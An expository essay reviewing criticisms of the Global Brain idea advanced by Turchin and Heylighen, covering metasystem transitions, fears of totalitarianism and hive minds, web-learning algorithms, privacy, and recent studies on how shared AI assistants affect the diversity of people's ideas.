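# Criticisms of the Global Brain idea and the replies of Turchin and Heylighen

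## What the global brain is, and who defended it

The global brain is the network of all people, computers and communication links on Earth, seen as one distributed system that processes information and makes decisions. The idea grew out of a much older comparison between society and a living body, in which factories digest raw materials, roads and railways serve as arteries, and the army and police act as an immune system. The global brain adds a nervous system to this comparison. The Belgian systems theorist Francis Heylighen, in *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, traces the comparison back at least to Aristotle and credits the phrase "global brain" to Peter Russell, a British physicist who used it in the early 1980s. The idea gained a wider following in the 1990s, as the World Wide Web grew.

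Heylighen was also one of its main defenders. He worked in the Principia Cybernetica Project, a small collaboration that Valentin Turchin and Cliff Joslyn began in 1989 to build a whole philosophy on the theory of evolution and on cybernetics, the study of how systems of any kind communicate and steer themselves. Critics said the three men were describing a hive, a surveillance state or a dictatorship, and had mistaken a hope for a law of nature. Much of the disagreement depends on a few technical terms, and on the fact that "global brain" can mean two different things.

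### A brain, a body and two senses of the term

Heylighen set out the basic definitions in 2000 in *The Global Brain FAQ*, on the website Principia Cybernetica Web. He describes the global brain as a self-organizing network whose "thought" processes are spread over all its components, with no person, organization or computer in charge. He treats this network as the mind of a superorganism (an organism whose parts are themselves organisms) whose body is the world's people together with their tools, buildings and cars.

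Biologists apply the word "superorganism" to ant nests and beehives. It fits human society less well, as Heylighen acknowledged. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Social Superorganism and its Global Brain*, he compared people to the cells of sponges and slime moulds, which can live alone or together, and pointed to the conflicts that remain between individuals and groups. Heylighen (2007), in *The Global Superorganism*, was more cautious still, saying that whether society strictly is a superorganism matters less than how far it helps to model it as one. He had been less careful elsewhere on the earlier page, where he wrote that the superorganism "seems to turn from a metaphor into a reality".

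He distinguished two senses of "global brain" when he asked whether it could force anyone to act against their will. In the narrow sense, it is an intelligent web, a set of algorithms that rearrange links and recommend pages. He replied that this only gives advice, which users can accept or ignore. In the wide sense, it is the whole global community that interacts over the Internet. That community can adopt binding rules, for instance on carbon dioxide emissions, which people will have to obey as they obey their country's laws. He added that similar and probably more rigid rules would have come about without a global brain.

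The reassuring part of the answer therefore applies only to the narrow sense of the global brain. It does not address the fear of a world state, which has little to do with hyperlinks. The same distinction appears in Principia Cybernetica Web's material on consciousness. Heylighen thought that the global community was slowly becoming aware of itself, but that the algorithms could not yet monitor themselves. It helps to check which sense each later reply concerns.

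### The metasystem transition

The theory underneath all this is Turchin's. Its central concept is the metasystem transition, the step in which several systems join and a new level of control over them appears. Turchin and Joslyn give the formal version in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Metasystem Transition*. Take a system S and make some number of copies of it, possibly with variations. Unite the copies in a new system S′, which also contains a mechanism that controls how the copies behave and how new ones arise. S′ is then a metasystem with respect to S. If A is the activity at the top level of the old system, the new level brings a new activity A′, and

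control of A = A′

This is a definition by function. It allows an observer to identify a transition without knowing exactly how the systems involved are built.

The standard example is the origin of multicellular organisms. A cell that can survive on its own divides, and the daughter cells stay together. Control at this stage is rudimentary. Something holds the cells together, but no separate part of the clump does the controlling. The cells then specialize and form tissues, the tissues form organs, and eventually hormones and nerves regulate the whole. Once some control exists, the parts under it also tend to multiply, which is how small clumps of cells evolved into bodies the size of present-day animals. A page of Principia Cybernetica Web (1996) extends this pattern of growth to human society in a short phrase.

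Cells have rarely evolved into complex organisms, so the biology is less encouraging than the summary makes it sound. Heylighen and Campbell (1995), in *Selection of Organization at the Social Level*, drew on the biologist Leo Buss, who looked at 23 groups of protists, mostly single-celled organisms. Seventeen of the groups have multicellular members, but only three lineages (plants, fungi and animals) developed specialized cells in more than a handful of species. The difficulty is that cells compete, since each can spread its own line by dividing, whether or not that helps the body. Bodies limit this competition because their cells carry the same genes and they reproduce through germ cells, so that natural selection acts on the organism as a whole.

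Turchin and Joslyn expected people to integrate as cells had because they counted the formation of human society as a metasystem transition that had already happened, with culture as the new level. In their scheme, culture is the control of thinking, much as a complex reflex is the control of a simple one. Joslyn, Turchin and Heylighen (1992) described language as a common extension of the brains of all members of society, a shared model of reality that preserves the experience of earlier generations. Turchin thought the integration would go much deeper. In a 1981 passage that Heylighen and Campbell quote, he had no doubt that people's nervous systems would one day exchange information directly, and he expected something like a merging of individual souls into an "Over-Soul", a word he took from Emerson.

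Heylighen reached a similar conclusion through a more economic argument. People who specialize work more efficiently, but they must cooperate more because they depend on others for everything they no longer produce. Dependable cooperation then makes further specialization safe. Over time, this loop turns a collection of similar individuals into a whole with different, interdependent parts. Cheap transport and communication extend the process across borders, so a poor harvest in one country affects production in a second, share prices in a third and jobs in a fourth. To cope with such chains of effects, society needs better ways of gathering and processing information, which is the role of the nervous system. In *The Future of Humanity*, on Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen and Joslyn presented a new metasystem transition as a prediction of the theory, with a global brain as one of its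 features. On the same page, they warned against naive extrapolation from past evolution.

Some members of this circle had doubts too. Three years before the project began, Joslyn (1986) reviewed two of Turchin's books in *The Phenomenon of Science, by Valentin F. Turchin*. He objected that the new level in a metasystem transition should appear after its parts, whereas mind and culture undoubtedly arose together. Heylighen and Campbell argued that selection can favour better integrated bodies and nations because these compete with others of their kind, but they could see no such "node of selection" for the world as a whole. This looks like the more serious objection, because selection on whole organisms kept their cells cooperating, and such selection is absent at the scale on which a global brain would have to form.

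### The people and the project

Turchin (1931–2010) trained as a physicist in Moscow and became one of the Soviet Union's leading computer scientists. In 1968 his book on Soviet society, *The Inertia of Fear*, came out in samizdat, the underground press, and he lost his research laboratory. He defended the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov and founded the Moscow chapter of Amnesty International. In 1974 he also lost his post. According to the biography on Principia Cybernetica Web, the KGB persecuted him, and he faced almost certain imprisonment before the Soviet Union expelled him and his family in 1977. That year Columbia University Press published *The Phenomenon of Science*, in which he described the history of life and thought as a series of metasystem transitions. He later taught computer science at the City University of New York.

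Joslyn, a systems scientist, founded the Principia Cybernetica Project with Turchin in 1989. Heylighen, who had a doctorate in physics from the Free University of Brussels, joined in 1990. *Foundations and Methodology for an Evolutionary World View* (Heylighen, 2000) explains the name. Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica* had used mathematical methods to lay the foundations of mathematics, and the project hoped to use cybernetic tools to do the same for cybernetics. It opened a mailing list in 1991 and a website in 1993, when the Web was new, and by 2000 the site held some 2,000 linked documents. In 1996 Heylighen and the American mathematician Ben Goertzel founded the Global Brain Group, a discussion forum for people who had published on the subject. It began with about ten members, who did not talk much. Goertzel recalled in *Francis Heylighen* that the best early discussions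 were about freedom and whether brain-like computer networks would take it away. Heylighen's university page, *Francis Heylighen*, describes the Principia Cybernetica Project as "essentially dormant" since Turchin's death.

### How a web could learn

Most of the theory is very general, but Heylighen and his doctoral student Johan Bollen also designed algorithms for the narrow kind of global brain. Their proposal, web learning, is based on a rule from neuroscience named after the psychologist Donald Hebb. Under this rule, the connection between two neurons grows stronger when they fire in close succession. In web learning, pages act as the neurons and links as the connections. If a user consults two pages within a short interval, the link between them gains weight, or a new link appears if there was none. Each page displays only the links above a minimum weight.

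Suppose, for example, that 100 people visit page A, and that shortly afterwards 70 of them go on to page B and 2 to page C. For simplicity, let the weight of a link be the share of visitors who make the move, and let the site display links with a weight of 0.05 or more. The link from A to B has a weight of 0.70 and remains visible, while the link from A to C has a weight of 0.02 and may disappear. If 40 of the 70 continue from B to page D soon after reading A, the algorithm creates a direct link from A to D with a weight of 0.40, and later visitors can skip B. The link from A to C can return if enough readers of A start to find C through a search engine, because the rule counts pages that people read close together, however they reached them.

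Heylighen gave two accounts of what happens to links that an author has put on a page by hand, and they do not quite agree. In his 2007 account, a link between documents that people rarely use together should weaken and may eventually disappear. In the earlier FAQ on Principia Cybernetica Web, he assured readers that web learning only suggests additional links and leaves the author's own in place. In that case, the link to C can vanish only if the algorithm had added it. The difference matters because a web that only adds links is much easier to defend against the charge of burying unpopular pages than one that also removes links.

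The weights could also support a crude kind of thinking. A software agent would start from a few concepts and pass "activation" along the links, with more going along the stronger ones, until it reached other relevant pages. In Bollen and Heylighen's prototype, the words "building", "work" and "paper" brought up "office". Doing this for the whole Web would be harder, because thousands of separate servers would need a common way to share their data. Heylighen mentioned that one huge central database of browsing behaviour could avoid this problem, but he thought it fit poorly with the idea of a distributed brain.

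### Why the vocabulary alarmed people

In cybernetics, control means keeping a system near its goal by correcting deviations, whether or not anyone gives orders. Sweating and shivering control body temperature in this sense. Heylighen's favourite social example was the market. When a good runs short, its price rises, producers make more of it, and the shortage shrinks without anyone commanding it. But Heylighen acknowledged that the words "control" and "collective" reminded many readers of Stalinism, and that the picture of people as cells in a larger body recalled the states Hitler and Stalin had built.

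"Hierarchy" was hardly a better word. Turchin used it for the successive levels of control that metasystem transitions produce, but one of the examples he and Joslyn chose was the formation of an army from conscripts. "Superorganism" continued an old practice of comparing society to a body. Heylighen retells how the Roman consul Menenius Agrippa calmed rebellious plebeians by telling them that the hands should not rise against the rest of the body, as an example of how such comparisons have served those in power. Marxists distrusted them for that reason, and free-market economists disliked them because they seemed to subordinate the individual to the collective.

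Unlucky wording does not explain the whole reaction, though. Heylighen and Campbell conceded that the rejection of social control was "more than a superficial emotional reaction". They cited William Powers, whose theory of control Heylighen himself relied on. Powers denied that any control system exists above the level of the individual, because a society has no unified goal and no common perceptions. Heylighen and Campbell defined social control very broadly as any constraint that makes individuals act more for the benefit of the social system than they otherwise would, which includes conscience, market prices and the police. This definition does not distinguish a free society from an unfree one, so the defenders of the global brain needed further arguments to show which kind they had in mind.

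The arguments that followed fall into three disputes. The first is about totalitarian integration, a danger that Turchin knew at first hand and raised himself. The second is about individuality and privacy: whether people inside such a network would still think for themselves, and how much information the network would hold about them. The third is about whether evolution is inevitably taking humanity towards a benign global brain. Joslyn had touched on this as early as 1986, when he complained that Turchin kept writing about "Nature" as if it had tasks to complete.

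## Turchin on totalitarian integration

Turchin described the danger of a totalitarian world society before his critics did, and his writings contain many passages they could quote. He knew the subject from experience, having lost his laboratory and later his post under Soviet rule.

### Why integration needs free people

In *The Phenomenon of Science*, Turchin builds his argument on a conflict between the need for social integration, which binds people together more and more closely, and the need for each person to remain free and creative. He thought integration had never gone faster, and that modern nations were imposing needs, tastes and opinions on their citizens, who felt that they were turning into standard parts of a machine.

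Turchin did not think integration could stop, because culture and human power over nature would then stop growing too. But he also thought evolution had come to depend on individual creativity. In what he called the age of intellect, people deliberately create new forms of organization. Creativity in his sense means going beyond the rules of an existing system, so neither a computer that follows a known procedure nor a person who writes a stereotyped article is creative. A state therefore cannot produce creativity by giving orders, and a society that crushes the individual destroys the source of its progress.

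Turchin hoped that each new stage of integration would bring only minor outward restrictions and would free the creative part of the personality. Anyone who thinks this is impossible has to put either freedom or integration first, and Turchin disliked both results. Putting freedom first leads to individualism, which treats society as an arrangement for peaceful coexistence and private benefit. He thought individualism gave life no higher meaning and survived only as a parasite on traditional religion. In his view, when religion declines, individualism grows until people turn to totalitarianism in protest. A totalitarian society has a state hierarchy, usually headed by one person or a small group, and an ideology that everyone must adopt as a personal worldview.

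Turchin describes the "totalitarian person" as someone with prohibitions he cannot break. He may be an inquisitive scientist whose curiosity fades as he approaches certain subjects, or a brave man who would die for his country but trembles before its leader. He considers himself honest and says things he knows to be false, without connecting the two. He will kill if it is "necessary", without asking whether it really is. In return he gets the feeling of belonging to something enormous. Turchin believed that people have an inner need for integration, and that totalitarianism is strong because it partly satisfies that need.

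Turchin argues that when the totalitarian person realizes he is a slave, he rejects every collective and cares only about himself. He believes in nothing and so submits to everything. In this way totalitarianism produces individualists. Heylighen and Campbell described something similar in the Soviet Union, but they explained it by privilege. Senior officials had special shops with cheap Western goods, and their children had easier access to universities. Ordinary workers knew this, and their cynicism encouraged them to look after themselves. There is less evidence for Turchin's claim that individualism leads back to totalitarianism. He gives no historical case of it, and Russia in 1917 was hardly a country of unchecked individualists.

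### Whether totalitarianism must decay

Turchin called totalitarianism "the abortion of social integration". It creates unity by smoothing out the differences between people until they lose what makes them human. He wrote that it is "doomed to rot and decay" because it also destroys the source of creativity.

The Soviet Union's breakup in 1991, fourteen years after the English edition appeared, looks like a success for the theory. Turchin had made a longer case against Soviet rule in *The Inertia of Fear*. Joslyn called its expanded English edition of 1981 a scathing indictment of totalitarianism. Heylighen later explained the Soviet failure in cybernetic terms in *The superorganism* (2000), on Principia Cybernetica Web. A controller needs feedback on the effect of each action so that it can correct the next one. Soviet planners sent commands from the top with little regard for what happened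 when people carried them out. They also faced what economists call the calculation problem. No central agency could work out, for example, exactly how many left shoes a population needed, and without feedback it could not correct its mistakes. Heylighen thought that the resulting inefficiency contributed to the collapse.

The defenders of the global brain needed a broader argument than this. It explains why rigid central planning wastes resources, but a dictatorship could plan better, without becoming any freer, by watching its citizens more closely to get better information. Heylighen also remarked that ancient kingdoms and empires had the same ruthless, centralized organization. Some of them lasted for centuries, so decay can be very slow.

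Heylighen and Turchin disagreed about what totalitarianism is. Heylighen blamed the selfishness of rulers who want to keep their power and privileges. Turchin thought it drew its strength from a real need among the ruled. If Turchin was right, restraining the powerful is not enough, because people may welcome a totalitarian order for the sense of unity it gives them.

Awkwardly for his argument, Turchin reports in his own chapter that the number of scientific workers was doubling every 7 years in the Soviet Union, compared with every 10 in the United States and 15 in Western Europe. These figures don't measure creativity, but they suggest that a totalitarian state can support a great deal of research. His example of a scientist whose curiosity stops at certain subjects shows how such a state can allow creativity in physics while forbidding it in politics.

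"Doomed to rot and decay" is best read as a prediction that totalitarian societies will fall behind freer ones. Turchin gave no date for it and no way to measure the decay. A totalitarian world state would have no rivals to fall behind, so for a global society, the case that matters most here, the prediction is closer to a hope. A society can also stop developing without falling apart. Turchin himself called ant society absolutely stable.

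### Scientific control and shared values

Turchin did write the passages that alarmed his critics. In the same chapter, he says that progress is impossible without "scientific control of society", because science, production, politics and ideology are growing into a single system. Soon afterwards he writes that science claims to be the "supreme judge and master" of society, but he questions whether it can fill this role, since it cannot choose society's goals.

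But Turchin still takes a goal from the theory of evolution. He concludes that the highest good is a constructive contribution to the evolution of the universe, and that people should discard traditional values that conflict with this goal "as ruthlessly as we suppress animal instincts". He adds that accepting the goal takes an act of will, which logic cannot force on anyone. Readers who had lived under an official doctrine of historical progress might still have felt uneasy.

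This chapter already describes the merging of souls that Turchin predicted in 1981, under the name "Supreme Soul". He allowed that individual consciousness might survive unchanged while a higher system of control governed the joined nervous systems. But he found a merger "both more probable and more attractive", since the new mind need never die. This is hard to reconcile with "Integration and Freedom". If the individual's free creative act drives evolution, merging individuals would seem to put that act at risk, and Turchin does not explain how it would survive.

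*The Inertia of Fear* raised the same suspicion in a more political form. Turchin followed a part on "Totalitarianism" with one on "Socialism", which he favored. Joslyn quotes his definition of socialism as a religion whose supreme goal is the integration of mankind. Turchin used "religion" to mean a set of ultimate desires, regardless of any belief in spirits. Several reviewers thought the result illiberal, which surprised him. In *The Institutionalization of Values*, Turchin (1982) quotes Michael Scammell, who wrote in the London *Times* that he "disagrees with political pluralism", and Joshua Rubenstein, who compared him with Solzhenitsyn in *The New Republic*.

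Turchin probably made matters worse by answering them with a proposal for a "metaparty" or "metachurch" that would integrate society intellectually and spiritually, as the Church had once done. Two professors, Harold Berman and Robert Imbelli, responded in letters to the magazine (*Values & Consensus*). Imbelli, a theologian, sympathized with the aim but asked who would decide which values serve the common good, and he considered the metachurch utopian. Berman, who taught law at Harvard, saw a serious danger in calling for agreement on ultimate values without naming them. It reminded him of Italy and Germany in the 1920s and 1930s, when people were told that they needed unity above all and that the leader would tell them which values to share. He accepted that Turchin wanted the opposite, but his objection still stands because whoever holds power can fill in the missing values.

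### The dispute on CYBSYS-L

Turchin and Joslyn announced the Principia Cybernetica Project on the mailing list CYBSYS-L in the autumn of 1989. They posted a general proposal and 21 numbered theses, *The Cybernetic Manifesto*. In the theses they predicted a world society with a world government and, later, immortal "human super-beings" formed by directly connecting people's nervous systems. They stressed that this integration "can only be free", and expected only a small part of humanity to choose it. Everyone else would live on as "human plankton", unable to compete with the super-beings, who would ultimately control the universe.

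The debate that followed was heated. The computer scientist Joseph Goguen was the most outspoken critic, but his case survives only through the people he was criticizing. Heylighen and Joslyn's two-sentence summary in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Criticisms of Principia Cybernetica* (1993) says that he took words such as "control", "hierarchy" and "integration" as signs of a dangerous totalitarian ideology. Joslyn and Turchin answered that human freedom was essential to their philosophy, that readers should take the words mainly in an abstract, technical sense, and that a metasystem transition makes a system more free.

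The appeal to the technical meaning of "control" does not help them much. Control in cybernetics can be as harmless as a thermostat, but the manifesto's own definition also covers a dictator's rule. Under that definition, a will controls a system when the actions it chooses constrain the system's freedom.

Joslyn explained in his 1986 review that a metasystem transition makes something variable that used to be fixed. An animal that cannot learn always responds to a given stimulus in the same way, while one that can learn may try several responses and keep the best, and is freer in this sense. But only the animal gains this freedom, not the reflexes it now controls. Similarly, an army can do far more than its conscripts could separately, though each conscript can do less than before. The charge of totalitarianism is about the freedom of the parts, but Turchin and Joslyn were defending the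 freedom of the whole.

Goguen also objected to the project's search for consensus. He held that all opinions are valuable and that none should be privileged. Others with postmodernist or social constructivist views repeated the point, although Gordon Pask, a leading constructivist, welcomed the project. Heylighen and Joslyn admitted that this criticism was harder to answer briefly. They argued that new ideas come from confronting different opinions, and that people who do not try to agree will keep the opinions they have. They did not intend to impose a consensus, and did not expect to reach a complete one in the foreseeable future. Dissenters could have their views added to the project, if only as a "discussion node".

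This is a good answer for a website. But they also wrote that a discipline "or a society" needs a broad consensus on concepts to advance. A society can use schools, courts and police to produce agreement, so Imbelli's question about who decides on the values arises again.

### Whether cells keep their freedom

Turchin's main argument that integration is compatible with freedom is an analogy between society and the body. He argued that cells in a body still exchange matter with their surroundings and reproduce by division, and that the body's life arises through these functions. The corresponding function of a human being, in his view, is the free creative act, so an integrated society should preserve that too. He and Joslyn repeated the argument in the last thesis of the manifesto.

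The biology suggests the opposite. Cells in a body keep their metabolism but lose the freedom to divide. Most neurons stop dividing permanently, which is a problem for a theory about a global nervous system. Other cells divide only when signals from around them allow it. Heylighen and Campbell describe these controls as many local influences, some encouraging and some inhibiting, with no central coordination. Damaged cells often destroy themselves, and the immune system kills many of those that do not. Cancer results when a line of cells escapes these controls and keeps dividing.

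If society resembled a body, it would let people create only where their creativity was useful to the whole. Soviet physicists were in an uncomfortably similar position. A cell held in check by all its neighbours is no freer than one controlled from a centre, so the lack of a central authority offers little reassurance.

A defender could fall back on the weaker claim that the whole depends on its parts, as a body dies if its cells stop working and a society stagnates if its people stop creating. This is true, but it doesn't show that the parts are free, since a farmer also depends on the cattle he controls.

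*References on the Global Brain / Superorganism*, the project's own bibliography on Principia Cybernetica Web, reports Heylighen and Campbell's conclusion that humanity cannot yet count as a superorganism. People today may be free partly because they are still so loosely integrated. If so, their present freedom is weak evidence of how much they would keep in a tighter union.

### Who would enforce the safeguards

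Turchin set out his own doubts under the heading "Questions, Questions". People could already manipulate one another's desires, and he wondered what would happen once scientists understood the brain in detail. He feared a trap that Yevgeny Zamyatin and Aldous Huxley had described in their novels, a completely stable society whose members feel completely happy. This is a harder problem for him than Stalinism, because nobody inside such a society would want to protest.

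Turchin proposed two safeguards. The first is that no control structure must ever become permanently the highest, so that a further metasystem transition always remains possible. The second is that humanity should keep as many variations alive as it can, even if only in miniature, because evolution may be wandering in a labyrinth and may need to return to a corridor it passed by. He suggested a "conscious parallelism" in solving social problems, which presumably means trying several solutions side by side.

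The rule against final control does not protect the people at the bottom. They may need to remove a control, but a metasystem transition adds one. Variety would protect them better, since they could leave a bad society for a different one. However, it is unclear how much variety would survive under the world government that Turchin and Joslyn predicted in 1989.

Turchin does not say who would enforce either safeguard. He asks whether guarantees are possible, and whether it would be enough for people to know that they need further development. He sees reason to hope, because people who have grasped the idea of evolution do not seem to give it up.

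He came closest to a mechanism in *The Inertia of Fear*, with a plan for government that Joslyn describes in some detail. Relatives and close friends would form groups of perhaps ten people. Each group would choose one member by consensus to sit in a group at the next level, where the representatives would have time to get to know each other well, and so on up to the whole world. The members of any group could recall a representative from any higher level. If N is the population and v the size of a group, the number of levels is

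d = log N / log v

For five billion people in groups of ten, this gives about 9.7 levels. Someone at the top would belong to a group at every level and have nine close relationships in each, or about 87 in all. Turchin thought a person could maintain fewer than a hundred, so this is just within his limit.

The right of recall would give ordinary people some power over those above them. But they would know only their own representative well and would have to judge someone eight levels up by hearsay, which the plan was supposed to avoid. Heylighen and Campbell also found that people who work face to face in close-knit groups tend to cover up for each other and to treat higher management and even their customers as outsiders. They noted that organizations have tried having subordinates criticize their superiors openly, but that these practices did not last because the superiors could retaliate.

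## Whether the network would cost people their individuality and privacy

Turchin worried about who would hold power in an integrated society. Critics who raise the hive mind objection fear that, even with no one in power, closely connected people will come to think alike and defer to whatever the group produces.

### Lanier on the hive mind

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier made the best-known version of this case in *Digital Maoism* (2006). He criticized online collectivism in general rather than Heylighen's theory. He saw a revival of the belief that the collective is wiser than its members and should therefore have great influence.

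Lanier accepted Wikipedia as an experiment, although his entry kept describing him as a film director because he had made one short film about fifteen years earlier. Whenever anyone corrected this, another editor restored the error within a day. He objected to the authority people gave anonymous text, because readers who cannot tell who is speaking lose part of the meaning. He was harsher about sites that combined the results of other sites. On 27 May 2006 one of them, popurls, carried a story about an ice cream eating record but nothing about a new approach to diabetes that might prevent nerve damage. He saw the same reliance on anonymous, combined work in large organizations, which had begun to ask him as a consultant for survey answers and small edits to a group essay. He thought they liked this because nobody had to take responsibility for a decision.

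He agreed that crowds can be clever. When students guess how many jellybeans are in a jar, for example, the average usually comes very close. He thought a collective was more likely to do well if it did not set its own questions, if its answers could be judged by a simple result, such as a number, and if individuals checked the information it relied on. He expected it to become unreliable if even one of these conditions was missing.

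Web learning, Heylighen and Bollen's scheme in which links grow stronger with use, does rather badly by this standard. Users bring their own questions, but a link's weight shows only that people followed it, and no editor checks the result. Lanier thought that a single layer of page ranking, such as Google's, did little harm, and that trouble came when algorithms processed the output of other algorithms. Heylighen proposed something of this kind in 2007, expecting page ranking to work even better on links that had already adapted to their users.

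Several people who replied to Lanier on the website Edge thought he had misdescribed his opponents. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, denied having any particular faith in collectives and pointed out that individuals write the articles, using their own judgement. Howard Rheingold distinguished collective action, which people choose freely, from collectivism, which involves coercion and central control. Rheingold's distinction is a fair answer to Lanier's word "Maoism", but it does not settle whether people's thinking will narrow, because they can freely choose to copy one another.

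### Ashby's law and the Borg

Heylighen had already replied to the hive mind objection in 2000, on Principia Cybernetica Web. He used the example of the Borg, cyborgs in *Star Trek* who have no individual will, and argued that such a collective would be very inefficient. If everyone made the same choices, the network would be no smarter than one person. Even an ant colony depends on some ants straying and making new paths. If they all followed existing trails, the colony would starve once the food at the end of them ran out.

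Behind this reply is the law of requisite variety, which the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, presented as a kind of game. The world produces a disturbance, a regulator chooses a response, and the two together determine an outcome. Ashby assumed that if the regulator always gives the same response, each disturbance leads to a different outcome. In that case

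V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) / V(responses)

where V is the number of different possibilities.

Suppose a regulator has 3 responses to 12 disturbances and wants the same outcome every time. By the assumption, each response can produce a given outcome for only one disturbance, so the 3 responses can produce it for at most 3 disturbances. The 12 disturbances therefore lead to at least 12 / 3 = 4 outcomes. To get a single outcome, the regulator would need 12 responses. This matters to a living thing because it can survive only a few outcomes, such as a narrow range of body temperatures.

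The assumption often fails in nature. A tortoise's shell, one of Ashby's examples, reduces many different blows to the same negligible disturbance without any response from the tortoise. If every outcome of a given response came from two disturbances instead of one, the minimum in the example would fall from 4 outcomes to 2. Heylighen and Joslyn make a similar point in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, where they mention a bacterium that copes with a complicated environment with only two actions, increasing or reducing its random movement. A well-protected Borg could presumably also cope while being fairly uniform.

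A larger difficulty is that Ashby's law concerns what effective regulation requires, while Heylighen needed to show what kind of society would emerge. The law, which Ashby stressed does not depend on experiment, rules out certain combinations of disturbances, responses and outcomes, but it allows for a uniform world society that regulates itself badly. Better societies would replace it only if it had competitors, and Heylighen and Campbell could find no selection of this kind at the global level.

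Variety also does not require freedom. A society of castes, each trained from birth for a different task, could have many responses without giving anyone a choice. A uniform population could also have many responses if it used varied machines.

Heylighen also argued that the members should make their own decisions, because no central controller can match the variety of everything it controls. In his 2007 example, a hospital hires a cleaning firm, tells it which rooms to clean and how clean they must be, and leaves the method to the cleaners. This autonomy is limited, since the hospital still sets the goal and even a skilled slave could have had as much freedom to choose the method.

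### Shared rules and shared ideas

The 2007 paper raises another problem for the reply to the Borg comparison. Heylighen wrote that when people choose between options of similar value, they tend to take the one they meet most often, which makes it more common still. He expected fast global communication to bring all groups to a single standard fairly quickly, and gave this as a reason why the world would not split into rival blocs. But that expectation is hard to reconcile with his claim that a global society should have as many different strategies as possible.

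His best answer is that shared rules can widen choice. Driving on the left is as good as driving on the right, but everyone in a country has to use the same side. Each driver gives up a trivial freedom and in return can travel safely almost anywhere. Similarly, a common format for web pages lets people publish very different things.

The comparison is most convincing for rules whose content hardly matters. Heylighen acknowledged that global integration would leave governments and other groups less free to make their own rules, and some of those rules matter a great deal to people. He mentioned capital punishment, which some nations consider barbaric and others just. He responded that all ethical systems share most of their basic values and condemn murder, theft and lying. That may be so, but countries that agree that murder is wrong still disagree about how to punish it, and a single global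 rule would have to override some of their laws.

Ideas are a harder case than road rules, because a common source of ideas may make people's ideas more alike. Recent experiments on AI assistants give some evidence on this, since an assistant that millions of people consult resembles a shared part of a global brain. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, gathered 800 short texts in each of two fields, scientific hypotheses and stories. People wrote some of the texts alone, an AI model wrote others alone, and for the rest one drafted and the other finished. When asked why the stars might be disappearing one by one, people suggested an artist erasing an illusion, a huge cloud and aliens draining the stars' energy, while three of the model's answers all involved dark matter drifting across the galaxy.

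The researchers then calculated how the diversity of a whole group would change as more of its members used the same AI. If D is the average difference between two texts and x is the share of people who use the AI, then

D(x) = (1 − x)² D(without AI) + x² D(with AI) + 2x(1 − x) D(between the two)

Suppose, with invented values, that two texts differ on average by 0.6 if both were written without AI, 0.4 if both were written with it, and 0.6 if only one was. Diversity, the average difference across the group, falls from 0.60 to 0.55 when half the group uses the AI, and to 0.40 when everyone does. With values like these, the first users reduce diversity very little, and most of the loss comes after half the group has adopted the AI. In the experiment, diversity generally declined as use increased, most steeply when people just copied the AI's answer, while average quality rose. Using several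 AI models and letting people work with them more closely reduced the loss.

Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, found that the effect of AI depends on the stage at which people use it. They asked native and non-native speakers of English to invent metaphors without AI, with ideas from an AI, or with an AI that only polished the explanation of their own idea. They measured how similar each metaphor was to the average of the others, so a higher score means less variety.

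| Condition | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI supplies ideas | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI polishes explanations | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Taking ideas from the AI reduced variety in both groups, and the non-native speakers' greater variety was no longer detectable. Polishing left the metaphors nearly as varied as before but made the explanations more alike. Independent raters also gave higher creativity scores to people who had taken ideas from the AI. Heylighen's reply does not address this kind of conflict, in which a group may need variety while each member does better by giving some of it up.

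Another result of the experiment supports him. Dong and Yakura had three AI models imitate every participant, using details such as age, education and first language. The most varied set of imitations was only 75.3% as diverse as what people wrote without AI. AI models may therefore be a poor substitute for a variety of people, at least in inventing metaphors, though stronger models had appeared by the end of 2026. Both experiments used short creative tasks, so they cannot show whether using the same assistant for years would make people think alike.

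### The tyranny of the majority

Web learning promotes links that many people use, so it seems likely to hide what only a few people like. Heylighen addressed this "tyranny of the majority" in the FAQ on Principia Cybernetica Web. He first answered that web learning only adds links, which is hard to reconcile with his remarks that weak links may disappear. He also pointed out that each site would learn from its own visitors rather than from the general public, and that people with unusual tastes could still get personal recommendations.

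The algorithm could bury a page even if it never removed anything. Heylighen's own case for a global brain begins with the scarcity of attention, since a person can deal with only a few dozen messages a day. If an author provides 5 links and the algorithm adds 45 popular ones, fewer readers will follow the author's 5. Readers who follow the popular links strengthen them, much as a common standard drives out its rivals.

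His argument about small communities was stronger. He said web learning could help people find others like themselves, and his examples were Trotskyites, researchers in quantum gravity, lovers of sweaty feet and followers of the Heaven's Gate cult. This would increase the variety of groups but might reduce the variety within each one, because members would mostly see what other members liked. Heaven's Gate was a poor example, because 39 of its members had killed themselves together in 1997.

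A persistent minority can also dominate a network. Lanier suspected that one small subculture kept rewriting his biography because nobody else cared as much. Web learning might have a similar weakness. Heylighen promised that the algorithms would not record who the users were, but without that information they might not reliably distinguish a hundred readers from one reader, or one program, making the same move a hundred times.

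### Big Brother

In the FAQ on Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen responded to the fear that the global brain would become a high-tech "Big Brother". He explained that web learning needs only collective frequencies, such as how many visitors to *Playboy*'s site also visited *Penthouse*'s, and not the visitors' identities. Under a suitable standard, a server could record that some user X had gone from page A to page B but could not identify X. The profile used for personal recommendations would stay on the user's own computer. He admitted that no such standard existed and that many firms were already collecting information about their users.

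Jan Sliwa's *Do We Need a Global Brain?* (2013) describes a different kind of network, run by authorities on the advice of experts. It would consist of sensors all over the world and inside people's bodies, and devices that could act on their readings. Some of this was already under way in December 2011, when the British government announced plans to put health monitors in millions of homes. The plan was expected to cost about £750 million and save £1.2 billion a year. Even an electricity meter can show when someone switched on a toaster and how many people took a shower.

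Sliwa doubted that anonymity would protect people in such a network. Anyone who knows a patient's age, education and place of residence, or the dates of some treatments, may be able to find that patient's record without a name. A genetic code can identify its owner, and researchers cannot distort it without making the data useless.

Sliwa worried about dictators first. In German-occupied Poland, people forged identity cards, ran printing presses in cellars and hid Jewish neighbours, with the help of a few others who kept quiet. He thought that biometric passes, cameras and electricity meters would make this kind of resistance nearly impossible.

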